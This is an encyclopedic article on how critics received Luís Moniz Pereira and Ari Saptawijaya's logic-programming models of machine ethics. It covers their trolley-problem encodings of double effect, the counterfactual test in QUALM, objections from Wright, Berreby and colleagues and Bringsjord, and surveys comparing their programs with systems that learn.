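# Criticisms and reception of Luís Moniz Pereira's logic-based approach to machine ethics

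## What Pereira and Saptawijaya propose and how the book was reviewed

Machine ethics is the field that tries to build machines able to make or judge moral decisions. The Portuguese computer scientist Luís Moniz Pereira and his Indonesian colleague Ari Saptawijaya have worked since 2007 on a method that writes moral principles as logic programs, which are sets of facts and if-then rules from which a computer derives conclusions. Pereira, born in Lisbon in 1947, is a retired professor of Universidade Nova de Lisboa and the founding president of the Portuguese Artificial Intelligence Association. Saptawijaya teaches at Universitas Indonesia and took his doctorate in Lisbon with the thesis *Machine ethics via logic programming* (2015).

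Springer published Pereira and Saptawijaya's book, *Programming Machine Ethics*, in 2016. Most of it covers the moral reasoning of a single agent, and a shorter part covers how moral norms evolve in populations. They give a scientific and a practical reason for the work. They argue that a running model of moral reasoning may help psychologists understand how humans reason morally, and that autonomous machines in places such as hospitals will face moral dilemmas whether or not anyone has prepared them.

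### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs

Researchers usually sort moral machines by where the morality comes from. In a top-down approach, people state the moral principles and the machine applies them. In a bottom-up approach, the machine acquires moral behaviour from examples, feedback or simulated evolution. A hybrid approach combines stated principles with learning. In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) argue for hybrids because both pure approaches have advantages and disadvantages.

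The division predates today's language models but also applies to them. The bottom-up example in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) is Delphi, a model that learned from 1.7 million human annotations to predict how people judge everyday conduct. The paper also notes that explicit rules often do badly in complicated situations where context matters. MedEthEx, a 2006 program that advises on medical dilemmas, combines the two approaches. Its designers took a list of duties from biomedical ethics, and the program learned from sample cases when one action should take precedence over another.

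*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) repeats the argument that learning alone is not enough, because a machine cannot validly infer how people ought to behave from how they do behave or judge, so somebody must supply moral axioms. According to *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025), critics fault bottom-up models for offering no transparent justification, and some hybrids for being both rigid and opaque without a coherent moral theory to compensate.

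Pereira and Saptawijaya's programs for a single agent are top-down, meaning that people write the principle. The two men explicitly distinguish their method from work that trains neural networks or statistical systems on sample dilemmas.

### From a trolley dilemma to a program

Nearly all their papers use the trolley problem, a family of dilemmas that grew out of a 1967 article by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A trolley whose driver has fainted is heading for five people who cannot get off the track in time. In the bystander case, Hank can throw a switch that diverts the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one man. In the footbridge case, Ian can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Both acts save five people and kill one, yet most people in psychological studies, across very different populations, call Hank's act permissible and Ian's impermissible,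 and they have trouble saying why.

Their answers do fit the doctrine of double effect, the principle that a harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect of a good end but not as the means to it. In their 2011 chapter *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, Pereira and Saptawijaya set out to write programs that apply the doctrine and reach the same answers.

The bystander program begins with the facts that there is a side track, John is on it, and John is human. It then uses abduction, which is reasoning to assumptions that would explain an observation or achieve a goal. Here the assumptions are the actions open to Hank. He can always watch, but he can throw the switch only if there is a side track. A further declaration rules out doing both.

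The computer then derives what follows from each action. In plain words, with the arrow read as "if" and the comma as "and", the rules are these:

```
five die                           ←  Hank watches
trolley takes the side track       ←  Hank throws the switch
one man dies                       ←  trolley takes the side track, a human is on it
five saved, one killed
  but not intentionally            ←  trolley takes the side track, one man dies
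```

The program encodes the moral principle as an integrity constraint, a rule that excludes any solution in which a stated condition holds. Here the condition is intentional killing, defined as any ending in which the five survive because of a death labeled "intentional". A second constraint requires every action to lead to some observable ending, so the computer must work out the consequences of both options before it compares them. The program labels the death in the bystander case "not intentional", so the first constraint excludes neither action.

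The program then applies a preference for fewer deaths. Five people die if it watches and one dies if it throws the switch, so it discards watching and selects the switch. The preference is slightly biased toward inaction, because the program keeps watching if both options would lead to the same number of deaths.

For the footbridge case, Pereira and Saptawijaya replace the rules about the switch with rules about pushing. A heavy object on the track stops the trolley, and if that object is a person, the program labels the death "intentional". The constraint therefore rules out the push before the program counts lives, and only watching is left. They also test a version with a rock on the bridge beside the man. The program then selects pushing the rock, which saves the five and kills nobody, so the constraint bars using a person to stop the trolley but not pushing itself.

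The chapter covers six cases in all, and under the doctrine of double effect they come out as follows.

| Case | How the five would be saved | Label on the one death | Action selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | A switch diverts the trolley to a side track where a man stands | Not intentional | Throw the switch |
| Footbridge | Ian pushes a heavy man into the trolley's path | Intentional | Watch |
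| Loop track | A switch diverts the trolley to a loop, where a heavy man's body slows it | Intentional | Watch |
| Man-in-front | A switch diverts the trolley toward a heavy object with a man in front of it | Not intentional | Throw the switch |
| Drop man | A switch drops a heavy man from a bridge into the trolley's path | Intentional | Watch |
| Collapse bridge | A switch brings down a bridge, with a man on it, in front of the trolley | Not intentional | Throw the switch |

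All six results agree with the majority judgments that the legal scholar John Mikhail reported. The significance of this agreement depends on how each program labels intention, as shown in the third column. In the bystander program, the programmers wrote "not intentional" directly into the ending. In the other five, a rule assigns the label according to whether a human being or an inanimate object stops the trolley. The computer carries out the remaining steps, but the distinction that determines the verdict was built in from the start, hence the charge that the encoding decides the answer.

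The loop track is the case on which people disagree. Mikhail's subjects mostly judged the diversion impermissible, but according to the philosopher Michael Otsuka, most moral philosophers find it permissible. To account for the philosophers' view, Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect, which permits some acts done *because* a harm will occur, provided the agent does not act *in order that* the harm occur. On Kamm's analysis, diverting the trolley removes the original threat to the five but creates a new one, since the loop leads back to them. The man's presence removes the new threat, and the agent may count on that without aiming at his death.

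Pereira and Saptawijaya encoded this by counting a killing as intentional only if the agent first placed somebody on the track. They then wrote a version in which the loop may be empty, in which case the person at the switch would have to divert the trolley and then push a man in front of it. The program permits the diversion if the man is already on the loop but rules out the push if he is not. Kamm's distinction is subtle, and the method lets a programmer state it in a line or two and see which verdicts change, which is a strength.

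### ACORDA, Probabilistic EPA and QUALM

The book's eighth chapter, *Modeling morality using logic programming* (Pereira and Saptawijaya, 2016), applies each of the three systems that run these models to a different moral problem. ACORDA, which ran the trolley programs, generates possible actions, predicts their consequences and ranks the actions that satisfy the constraints. Probabilistic EPA adds probabilities to judge acts that nobody saw. QUALM adds counterfactuals, which are statements of what would have happened had something been different, and lets an agent adopt new moral rules while it is running.

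The example for Probabilistic EPA is a jury trial. A man from the footbridge lies dead on the track. A witness saw the defendant on the bridge, but no one saw a push. Evidence that the defendant was running in a hurry, or that the bridge was slippery, changes the probability that he pushed the man intentionally. The program returns "guilty" only if that probability is at least 0.95, the designers' threshold for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

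With QUALM, the programmer no longer has to label a death as intentional. In *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, a condensed account of their book, Saptawijaya and Pereira instead have the program test whether the goal would still have been reached if the harm had not happened. If not, the harm was a means to the goal, and the doctrine of double effect forbids the act. Otherwise, the harm was a side effect.

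Pereira and Saptawijaya apply the test to a case in which fog hides part of the side track, and the agent assumes the track is straight. On a straight track, the five are safe once the trolley turns, whether or not it hits the man, so his death is a side effect and diverting the trolley is permissible. When the fog lifts, the agent learns that the track loops back. The program updates that one fact, and diverting the trolley becomes impermissible because only the collision would save the five. The agent can still justify its earlier decision by what it knew at the time. Pereira and Saptawijaya have used the same kind of query to distinguish terror bombing from tactical bombing, a standard pair of cases in the literature on double effect.

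In another demonstration, the rules change in the middle of a task. A robot has to rescue a princess from a castle guarded by a giant spider and a human ninja. Following a rule to protect its own survival, it chooses to fight the ninja, which it is more likely to beat. The princess objects to the killing of humans, which leaves the robot with no acceptable plan. She then imposes a knight's rule to save her at any cost, and the robot fights the spider and loses. Like most of the others, this is a toy example. Saptawijaya and Pereira describe the work as a whole as a proof of possibility that touches only a few moral issues.

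### The reviews and the foreword

Sean Welsh's review in *Minds and Machines*, *Luís Moniz Pereira & Ari Saptawijaya, Programming Machine Ethics* (2016), was enthusiastic. Welsh, then in the philosophy department at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, compared the first machine ethicists to explorers debating how to get through a jungle, and wrote that this book's trail "cuts deeper and broader than any other book yet on the market". He called it a must-read for readers who want to formalise moral problems so that robots can solve them.

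Welsh also wrote that the book is mostly about programming normative rules into machines rather than deciding what those rules should be. This fits Pereira and Saptawijaya's own account of their work. In their 2011 chapter they described their goal as a toolkit for encoding "arbitrarily chosen moral rules", and in their later summary they disclaim any attempt to defend the doctrines they model or to resolve the dilemmas. The remark still limits what Welsh's praise covers, because a machine that applies a rule faithfully is no better than the rule.

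Robert Kowalski reviewed *Programming Machine Ethics* for *AI & Society* in March 2017. In the extract on Springer's page for the book, he praises its "huge range of relevant work" from philosophy, psychology and artificial intelligence and its "well-crafted computer implementations", and says it meets an important need. Publishers choose such extracts to recommend a book, so the lack of reservations in this one doesn't show whether the full review had any.

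Kowalski is a founder of logic programming and helped devise the framework for abduction that the trolley programs use, so his opinion of the implementations is an expert's. But he was already persuaded that logic programming is the right tool for ethics. He had argued for computational logic in machine ethics in a 2011 book, which Saptawijaya and Pereira describe in *Logic Programming Applied to Machine Ethics* as coming "on the heels of our work".

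Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, who builds ethical machines with a different and richer kind of logic, wrote the book's foreword. A year after the book came out, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, credited Pereira and Saptawijaya with one of the first formal models of the doctrine that a computer can run. They called the modelling "truly excellent" for its level but "insufficiently expressive".

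Govindarajulu and Bringsjord object that the doctrine of double effect depends on what an agent intends, and that ordinary logic handles intention, knowledge and belief badly because it lets one name for a thing replace another. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, and the owner is Moe. Ordinary logic then implies that the detective knows Moe is the killer, but the detective may not know that Moe owns the knife. They use special operators for mental states that block this inference.

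The trolley programs avoid that contradiction because they contain no statements about what anyone knows or believes, but the omission is also a weakness. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. Under the doctrine of double effect, only the other car acts permissibly. QUALM's counterfactual test checks how the harm is connected to a goal that the programmer supplies, so both cars pass if they are given the goal of sparing the person.

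Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's richer logic also had gaps in 2017. They hand-coded the obligation to save the people on the track, from which their program derives the agent's intention. They also acknowledged that the program could not handle uncertainty, for which Pereira and Saptawijaya had used Probabilistic EPA.

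## Where the moral rules come from and whether the program applies them itself

A review of Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gave an early defense of Pereira and Saptawijaya's first trolley paper, from 2007, using it as a counterexample to the book's case against top-down ethics. Wallach and Allen had concluded that top-down ethics is computationally unworkable for real-time decisions. They also doubted that anyone could reduce ethics to a consistent set of laws, given how complex people's moral intuitions are. The reviewer is evidently the philosopher Peter Danielson, since he cites Danielson's work on data mining as his own.

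Wallach and Allen took the trolley cases as evidence of how complicated human moral responses are. Danielson points out that Pereira and Saptawijaya drew something more useful from the same cases, a definite target for an engineer, because the shared judgments that the psychologist Marc Hauser and John Mikhail had reported fit the doctrine of double effect. The concrete rules that Wallach and Allen discuss are Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which he designed to generate stories and which have no such rationale. Danielson adds that people find top-down machines easier to understand, and that the trolley program gives reasons for its choices that humans can follow.

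This answers only part of Wallach and Allen's doubt. They were writing about utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, theories meant to cover every situation, whereas the trolley program applies one principle to a handful of cases. Danielson would probably not object to this narrow scope, because he thought moralities for special-purpose robots would be more tractable than human ethics in general. But his argument depends heavily on the claim that the judgments are widely shared, because without it double effect is just a principle that two programmers chose.

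### Double effect as a standard for machines

In *Rightful Machines*, a 2018 master's thesis at the University of Georgia, Ava Thomas Wright disputes both the principle and the evidence for it. She follows Kant in separating duties that a state may enforce, such as the duty not to murder, from ethical duties, which concern a person's reasons for acting and which nobody can enforce. She argues that a self-driving car should follow the enforceable duties, because the law determines who is liable for what the car does.

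Double effect depends on the agent's purpose. One person might turn the trolley to save five people, another for fear of punishment, and another because it is fun. Wright argues that all three are in the same legal position. On this view, double effect is the wrong standard for a machine even if it is good ethics, and she notes that many people think it is not good ethics.

Wright's own trolley programs use the legal elements of murder and of the necessity defense instead. They forbid pushing the man off the bridge, but return three incompatible answers for a driver who will kill somebody whichever way he steers. Wright accepts this because American law has not settled such cases and she thinks public institutions, not programmers, must settle them.

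Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, by contrast, write that criminality requires malicious intent and that double effect plays a central role in many legal systems. Wright's definition of murder does include malice, but in her programs knowing that somebody will die is enough to establish it. Pushing the man and turning the trolley both meet this condition, so it makes no difference whether the death is a means or a side effect.

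Wright's objection is serious for anyone who wants to put the trolley program in a car, but much less so for the idea of a toolkit for encoding whatever rules people choose. Wright wrote legal rules that ran in answer set programming, which is closely related to the language that Pereira and Saptawijaya use.

Pereira and Saptawijaya did, however, claim somewhat more than a toolkit. Their *Logic Programming for Modeling Morality* repeats the 2011 chapter's definition of an appropriate moral decision as one that conforms to what most people decide. This definition makes the survey figures important, and Wright went back to them.

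In the three variants of the trolley problem that were supposed to show double effect at work, 37%, 48% (the loop track) and 62% of Mikhail's subjects judged the act permissible. Pereira and Saptawijaya's table lists the loop case simply as "impermissible", which was the judgment of 52% of the subjects. Wright also notes that Mikhail himself called the data and the hypothesis preliminary.

The order of the questions also affects people's answers. Wright cites an experiment by Liao and colleagues in which subjects judged the same loop case after reading different cases. Of those who had first read a case like the footbridge, 44% chose to turn the trolley, compared with 68% of those who had first read a case like the bystander's.

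Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, however, cite a large study by Hauser and colleagues in which people's choices followed double effect regardless of the order of the dilemmas. The loop case is still a problem for anyone who relies on majority judgments. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, cite a survey in which 56% of respondents called the diversion permissible. By their own standard of majority judgment, double effect therefore gives the right answer for Mikhail's subjects but the wrong one for these respondents.

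Wright grants that people's intuitions are clearer about pushing the heavy man and about a driver who can steer away from the five. Danielson's appeal to shared judgments works for cases like those. But people are almost evenly split on the loop case, so a program's agreement with 52% of them shows little.

### Who decides that a killing is intentional

Wright's most damaging complaint is that the programmers, rather than the program, decide which deaths count as intentional. This complaint would stand even if the surveys were unanimous. She therefore concludes that the programmers tailored the encodings to produce the results they wanted, and writes, "There is no moral reasoning or decision-making going on in their models". A program that reasoned morally would, for example, have to work out whether double effect applies to the case.

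She finds other moral choices in the code. If Hank only watches, the program records five deaths but no killing. Pereira and Saptawijaya justify this briefly by saying that watching is an omission, whereas throwing the switch is an action performed to achieve a goal. They build this distinction into the wording of a rule, though philosophers have argued for decades about whether it matters.

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, three computer scientists in Paris, had made much the same complaint earlier in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (2015). They first criticize work in computational ethics generally for too easily embedding moral reasoning in the program. They then name Pereira and Saptawijaya, reproduce their rules for the switch and the push, and object that the program is "told" whether the outcome fits the ethical rule.

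In the footbridge program, the killing counts as intentional if a human stops the train and dies. Berreby and colleagues observe that nothing in those conditions concerns intention, so a programmer could attach the opposite label to the same words in another story. They also object that the programmers state the link between an action and its consequences instead of having the program infer it, which leaves no basis for judging responsibility. Each new dilemma also needs a new program, even when it shares most of its features with an old one.

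That last point is a little too strong, since the footbridge program also handled the rock without new rules about intention. But Saptawijaya and Pereira confirm that they modeled each trolley case individually. Berreby and colleagues credit them with showing how well this family of logics suits ethical reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. They deny, however, that the result is the general framework Pereira and Saptawijaya set out to provide.

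Their alternative begins with an ethics-free description of the world. A single scene contains the train, the five workers, the man on the side track and the man on the bridge, and the agent can either throw the switch or push the man on the bridge. The programmers specify how each action changes the positions of things, and the computer works out the train's movements and any collisions before it applies the ethical rules.

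Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, use four separate models to represent events, trace causes, evaluate outcomes as good or bad, and determine which actions are permissible. People still write all four, but they can replace one and keep the others. For example, they can apply a different theory of what is good to the same description of a trolley problem.

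Avoiding the label altogether is difficult. Dietz Saldanha, Hölldobler and colleagues (2018), in *The Weak Completion Semantics and Equality*, also fault Pereira and Saptawijaya for lacking a general method, and rework the bystander, footbridge and loop cases in a single formal system. Their program uses a description of the track to compute who dies. For the footbridge case, though, they add a line stating as a fact that throwing the man down is an intentional direct kill. They argue that one could derive this, because the death is a direct effect of the throw, but the program doesn't derive it.

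Wright's program for the footbridge also has hand-written facts, including that the push kills, that the agent knows this, that there is no alternative, and that letting the five die is inaction. Every program of this kind has to start from something a person wrote. The objection to the 2011 programs is that the hand-written part included the moral distinction they were supposed to apply.

### Deriving the means from the causal rules

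Pereira and Saptawijaya's best reply is QUALM's counterfactual test, which removes the label. The test counts the harm as a means only if the goal would not have been reached without it. Wright's chapter and both of the Paris papers criticize the older trolley programs and do not discuss this test.

Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Counterfactuals in Critical Thinking with Application to Morality*, evaluate the sentence in three steps, which they adapt from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation. They have published the test on a close relative of the bystander case and on several cases built like the footbridge. In plain words, with the arrow again read as "if", rules for the two basic cases could look like this:

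```
Bystander
trolley takes the side track  ←  Hank throws the switch
trolley hits the man          ←  trolley takes the side track, the man is on it
five survive                  ←  trolley takes the side track

Footbridge
the man is on the main track  ←  Ian pushes the man
trolley hits the man          ←  the man is on the main track
five survive                  ←  trolley hits the man
```

In the bystander case, the computer starts from the outcome, in which the trolley hits the man and the five survive, and uses abduction to find the action that explains it: Hank threw the switch. It holds that action fixed, suspends the rule that produces the collision, and stipulates that the trolley does not hit the man. Nothing else changes, so the man is still standing on the side track and the trolley still goes that way. The computer then checks whether the five survive. They do, because their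 survival depends only on the trolley leaving the main track. The man's death was therefore a side effect, and Hank may throw the switch.

In the footbridge case, the explanation is that Ian pushed the man. The computer again cancels the collision and keeps the rest. The five do not survive, because the only rule by which they survive requires the trolley to hit the man. The collision was therefore a means of saving them, so Ian may not push.

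Pereira and Saptawijaya's bombing examples have the same two causal structures. In terror bombing, civilian deaths terrify the enemy, which ends the war. In tactical bombing, the war ends because the bombs destroy a military target. The bombs also kill civilians, but those deaths play no part in ending the war.

This answers much of the criticism. None of the rules refers to intention, and the program derives the difference between a means and a side effect from how the rules connect. It can also give a more informative reason for its verdict, such as "without the collision, the five would have died" instead of "this killing was intentional."

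People still write the causal rules, and the two programs reach different verdicts because their last lines differ. If a programmer wrote in the bystander program that the five survive only if the trolley hits the man, which is in effect the loop case, throwing the switch would become impermissible. But where a track leads is a question of fact that someone with no views on ethics can check. An "intentional" label can't be checked that way, so using causal rules instead is an improvement, even though the programmer's choices still determine the result.

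Some of those choices are not purely factual. The programmer also decides which event to enter as the harm. In the footbridge rules above, the harm is the collision, as it is in Pereira and Saptawijaya's loop program. If the programmer instead adds a rule that the man dies if the trolley hits him, and enters his death as the harm, the computer cancels the death but leaves the collision in place. His body still stops the trolley and the five survive, so the test classifies his death as a side effect and the push passes. Defenders of double effect would reply that being hit by a trolley is too close to being killed for anyone to intend one without the other, but the test does not take closeness into account.

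The test also has trouble when either of two actions would have been enough to cause the harm. In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022), Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, who continue the Paris group's work, describe two factories that discharge waste into a lake at the same time. Either discharge alone would leave a village without drinking water, so stopping just one would not have prevented the harm. A simple "what if not" test therefore finds that neither factory caused it. Sarmiento and colleagues use a different definition of cause, under which both factories caused the harm.

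Pereira and Saptawijaya came across a case like this themselves. Two allied countries carry out a terror bombing together, and in the program the deaths caused by either one are enough to terrify the enemy. Pereira and Saptawijaya treat the bombing as a joint action and cancel both countries' killings at once, which gives the expected verdict that it is impermissible. If they had canceled only one country's killings, the other's would still have ended the war and the first country's would have counted as a side effect, so the right verdict depended on a person choosing which killings to cancel.

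The test also covers only part of the doctrine of double effect. Berreby and colleagues list four conditions: the act must not be wrong in itself, the harm must not be the means, the agent must not intend the harm, and the good must at least equal the harm. The counterfactual sentence deals only with means. On its own, it would let Hank divert a trolley away from one person and into five, since the five deaths would be a side effect of saving the one. The older trolley programs guarded against this with a preference for fewer deaths, and a complete system would still need something similar.

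### Belief, intention and quantities

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's objection about belief and intention applies to the counterfactual models too. They also described the underlying logic as propositional, meaning it treats whole statements as units, and wanted one that could make general statements about amounts of good and harm.

One of Saptawijaya and Pereira's examples shows why belief matters. The trolley is heading for the loop, and the man on the track is too light to stop it. The agent pushes a heavy cart off a bridge into the trolley's path and learns afterward that a heavy man was inside. To decide whether the doctrine of triple effect permits the push, the program evaluates the sentence "if the man had not been pushed, he would not have been hit". It evaluates the sentence as false because the agent pushed the cart and not the man, so the agent may claim that the push was permissible.

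That seems fair to an agent who didn't know anyone was in the cart, but the sentence doesn't mention what the agent knew. A second agent might look inside, see the man, and choose the cart for the extra weight. The facts about the cart, the man and the track are the same, so the sentence is false again and this agent gets the same excuse. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's logic, "there is nobody in the cart" and "the agent believes that there is nobody in the cart" are separate statements, and a rule can make permission depend on the second.

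Pereira and Saptawijaya have a partial substitute, which is to evaluate counterfactuals from the agent's point of view. The whole program can then represent what one agent believes at a given time, as it does when the fog lifts and the agent learns that the track loops back. Comparing the program before and after the agent learned about the man would distinguish the two cart-pushers. This method fails when a rule has to combine one agent's beliefs with the facts or with another agent's beliefs.

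The objection is less convincing on quantities. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require an action's benefit, summed over its effects and over time, to exceed its harm by a set amount. In their trolley simulation, each death counts as minus one and the threshold is 0.5. The criticism fits the bombing models, which contain no numbers. But Pereira and Saptawijaya's other programs count deaths, compare probabilities and use rules with variables, so the approach isn't limited to whole statements in the way that "propositional" suggests. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord take the numerical values of outcomes as given, so whoever supplies those values makes that moral judgment.

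Their own method of identifying a means is close to the counterfactual test. They remove every statement that mentions the things involved in the harm and check whether the good effect still follows, a method they admit is "far from perfect". They also add a condition that earlier formal treatments had left out: the agent would rather not have been in the situation at all. They did not implement this condition because it requires counterfactual reasoning that they considered too hard to automate for the time being. The condition also requires a way to represent what the agent would rather have happened, which Pereira and Saptawijaya lacked, although they had a working procedure for counterfactuals.

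## Scale, testing and the comparison with systems that learn

Every program described so far handles one small scene. Using the method in a hospital or on a road would raise two separate problems. The computer would need time to reach a decision, and someone would have to write the rules, exceptions and cases beforehand. Wallach and Allen were addressing the first problem when they judged top-down ethics unworkable in real time. Pereira and Saptawijaya have done technical work on speed, but someone would still have to write the rules for a faster program.

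### Computing time

Abduction can be slow because the computer searches through combinations of assumptions. Ten independent yes-or-no choices give 1,024 combinations. Saptawijaya and Pereira's system, TABDUAL, reduces the work with tabling, which means storing the solutions to part of a problem and reusing them when that part comes up again. When TABDUAL retrieves a stored solution, it checks that its assumptions do not contradict those already made in the new context.

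Saptawijaya and Pereira timed TABDUAL on a faulty program built as a chain of 1,001 levels, each depending on the one below. The system had to explain why an expected answer was missing. There are 101 possible explanations at level 100, and the same 101 plus 100 new ones at level 200. They ran the query at every hundredth level from 100 to 1,000, in order, on a 2.26 GHz machine with 2 GB of memory. Up to level 300, storing the solutions (tabling) took a little extra time. After that, TABDUAL was consistently faster than the same system with tabling switched off, and its running time grew more slowly.

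The test suits tabling, since each query contains the whole of the previous one. An agent that meets an unfamiliar dilemma may have few stored results to reuse. The chain also had no moral content, so the experiment is evidence that tabling reduces the computation needed for repetitive abduction, but it does not measure how long a moral decision takes.

TABDUAL also saves work on negative conclusions. To find actions that involve no intentional killing, the computer needs rules for when "intentional killing" is false, which it can derive from the rules for when it is true. If it writes all the derived rules in advance, their main part contains twice as many statements as the original program. TABDUAL can instead write four statements per original rule and build the rest only when the search needs them. For a rule with one conclusion and ten conditions, that means four statements instead of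 22. Saptawijaya and Pereira were thinking of realistic problems with huge numbers of rules, although their published moral examples are far smaller.

Pereira and Saptawijaya's 2009 newsletter article, *Computational Models of Morality*, suggested another way to save time. A framework could generate precompiled moral rules, so that an agent in a hurry would not have to reason from the start. They left this for future work. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) notes that when a system uses shortcuts to calculate consequences in time, somebody must verify that the answers are still correct. Precompiled rules would need the same check, and they would help only in situations that somebody had foreseen.

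### The labor of writing rules

Like the Paris group, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) complain in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* that Pereira and Saptawijaya need a different program for each case. They add that this redundancy can lead to inconsistencies. They also object to top-down systems in general, because experts cannot write enough detailed rules to cover every situation. For instance, a company's code of conduct may require honesty without specifying whether a particular sales pitch is honest.

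Exceptions make the task harder. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that if a machine follows its rules strictly, every exception requires an amendment, which can make a rule extremely long. Logic programming helps because a rule can hold by default. A programmer can write that a robot keeps medical records private unless it can show that an exception applies, and can later add exceptions on separate lines without changing the original rule. Somebody still has to think of the exceptions, however. Rules can also conflict, and in 2009 Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote that they still wanted to explore higher-level rules for resolving such conflicts.

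The situation must also be put in logical form. Describing a trolley track takes a few lines, but on a hospital ward somebody must choose which of a great many facts to enter, and that choice is partly a moral judgment. This problem is common to most of the field. About three-quarters of the systems that Tolmeijer and colleagues examined needed a person to prepare the input.

### How the 2020 survey classified the trolley program

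Tolmeijer and colleagues, a group of ethicists and computer scientists in Zurich, classified 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. They excluded complete books and theses, so the survey doesn't cover *Programming Machine Ethics* or Saptawijaya's thesis. They also excluded simulations of how ethics emerges, and included only one paper per author where the systems were similar. The main entry for Pereira's approach is the 2007 trolley paper, and there is another for a 2012 paper by Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira on decisions under uncertainty.

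The survey lists the 2007 program as top-down. It also calls the program "hybrid", in the sense that it mixes ethical theories by first applying a rule and then comparing outcomes. The program's input is a hand-coded logical description. The survey lists its evaluation as "face validity", which means that the authors report the expected results on a few examples.

Pereira and Saptawijaya compared their results with Mikhail's data, but they knew how most of Mikhail's respondents had answered when they wrote the rules. A more demanding test would use new cases, written by other people after the rules were finished.

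The survey includes GenEth, a program by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson that learns ethical principles from cases.

| System | Source of the morality | Evaluation | Explains its output | Code available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira and Saptawijaya (2007) | Top-down | Face validity | No | No |
| Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira (2012) | Hybrid | Face validity | Partly | No |
| Berreby and colleagues (2017) | Top-down | Example scenarios | Partly | Partly |
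| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) | Top-down | Logical proof | No | Yes |
| Anderson and Anderson's GenEth (2014) | Hybrid | Test against experts | Yes | Yes |

Over half of the papers had only an informal evaluation or none, and the rest were split about evenly between tests and formal proofs. A proof shows only that a verdict follows from the premises, which may themselves be wrong. Pereira and Saptawijaya's critics had therefore not shown that their own systems make better moral decisions.

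The survey's "no" under explanation can be reconciled with the praise in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews for reasons that humans can follow, if the two judgments concern different things. A person who reads logic programs can trace why the trolley program rejected the push, but the survey's criterion was whether a system itself gives users an understandable explanation. Only about 35% of the systems did. A nurse who wanted to know why a robot had refused an order would need such an explanation, because readable code would be of little use to her.

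QUALM, which the survey does not cover, improves on the 2007 program in both respects. Its counterfactuals supply a reason that a user could understand, and its code is public, so outsiders can test it on their own cases, a kind of test the early work lacked. *Welcoming "Programming Machine Ethics"* (2016), an announcement by the programming-tools company InterProlog, describes QUALM as an experimental open-source project and offers software for installing it and browsing its examples.

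### Trolley cases as a test of ethics

Such a test would still need correct answers to compare with the program's output. Tolmeijer and colleagues found no benchmarks in the field and no consensus on what the correct output is. Researchers have often used moral dilemmas as benchmarks instead. The philosopher Travis LaCroix argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) that this is a category mistake.

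LaCroix writes that philosophers design a dilemma to have no clear solution, then vary its details to see when people's intuitions change. They can then find a principle that explains a given set of intuitions, but this does not establish which act is right. A machine that gives the popular answer has only matched popular opinion, and LaCroix worries that companies will advertise the match as proof that a product is ethical.

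He mainly criticizes the Moral Machine experiment, an online game that collected almost 40 million responses to imaginary crashes of self-driving cars. Some of the same researchers then proposed automating such decisions by aggregating people's votes. Pereira and Saptawijaya appear only in a footnote, in a long list of works that cite Foot's trolley article.

The argument counts against their use of majority judgment as the standard for a machine, but not against using the trolley program as a model of human judgment, because LaCroix thinks the purpose of dilemmas is to explain intuitions. He also allows that dilemmas could validate a machine if people had already determined which ethical theory was correct. Someone who uses the programs as a toolkit has already chosen a theory and can use trolley cases to check that the code applies it faithfully, but this does not test whether the theory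 is correct.

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that no benchmark could measure whether an AI system is ethical. They would rather have researchers ask what values a system follows and whose values they are. Explicit rules make the first question fairly easy to answer.

Tolmeijer and colleagues are less pessimistic about testing. They argue that experts and the public largely agree on how to behave in many ordinary settings, and that runaway trolleys are very rare. They want specialists in each domain to collect typical cases with agreed answers. This proposal seems more useful for Pereira and Saptawijaya's programs, whose examples involve trolleys, bombings and a giant spider rather than routine work. A better test than any in the survey would be to give a program a few hundred ordinary requests on a hospital ward, including some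 its designers had never seen, and check whether it handles them as experienced nurses would want.

### Learning the rules from cases

In 2009 Pereira and Saptawijaya named inductive logic programming among the machine-learning methods they do not use. In this method, a computer looks for general if-then rules that fit a set of cases. This kind of learning is the closest to their own work because it produces rules people can read.

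Given the solutions to particular dilemmas, GenEth uses inductive logic programming to generate a general principle for choosing between actions. It represents each dilemma by its features, the duties at stake and the possible actions. The Andersons evaluate the principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, which the system passes if it performs as an ethical expert would. This is a stronger check than face validity, although the Andersons devised the test themselves and experts can disagree. People who use GenEth don't have to state the principle, but they still have to judge the cases it learns from.

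Dyoub and colleagues wanted the same kind of learning for a customer-service chatbot. In their 2019 example, a trainer enters facts about a possible answer and labels it ethical or unethical. One answer claims without evidence that a product is a healthy way to lose weight, and the trainer labels it unethical. The computer first infers that every answer is unethical. It narrows this rule after the trainer labels a second answer, which has supporting evidence, as acceptable.

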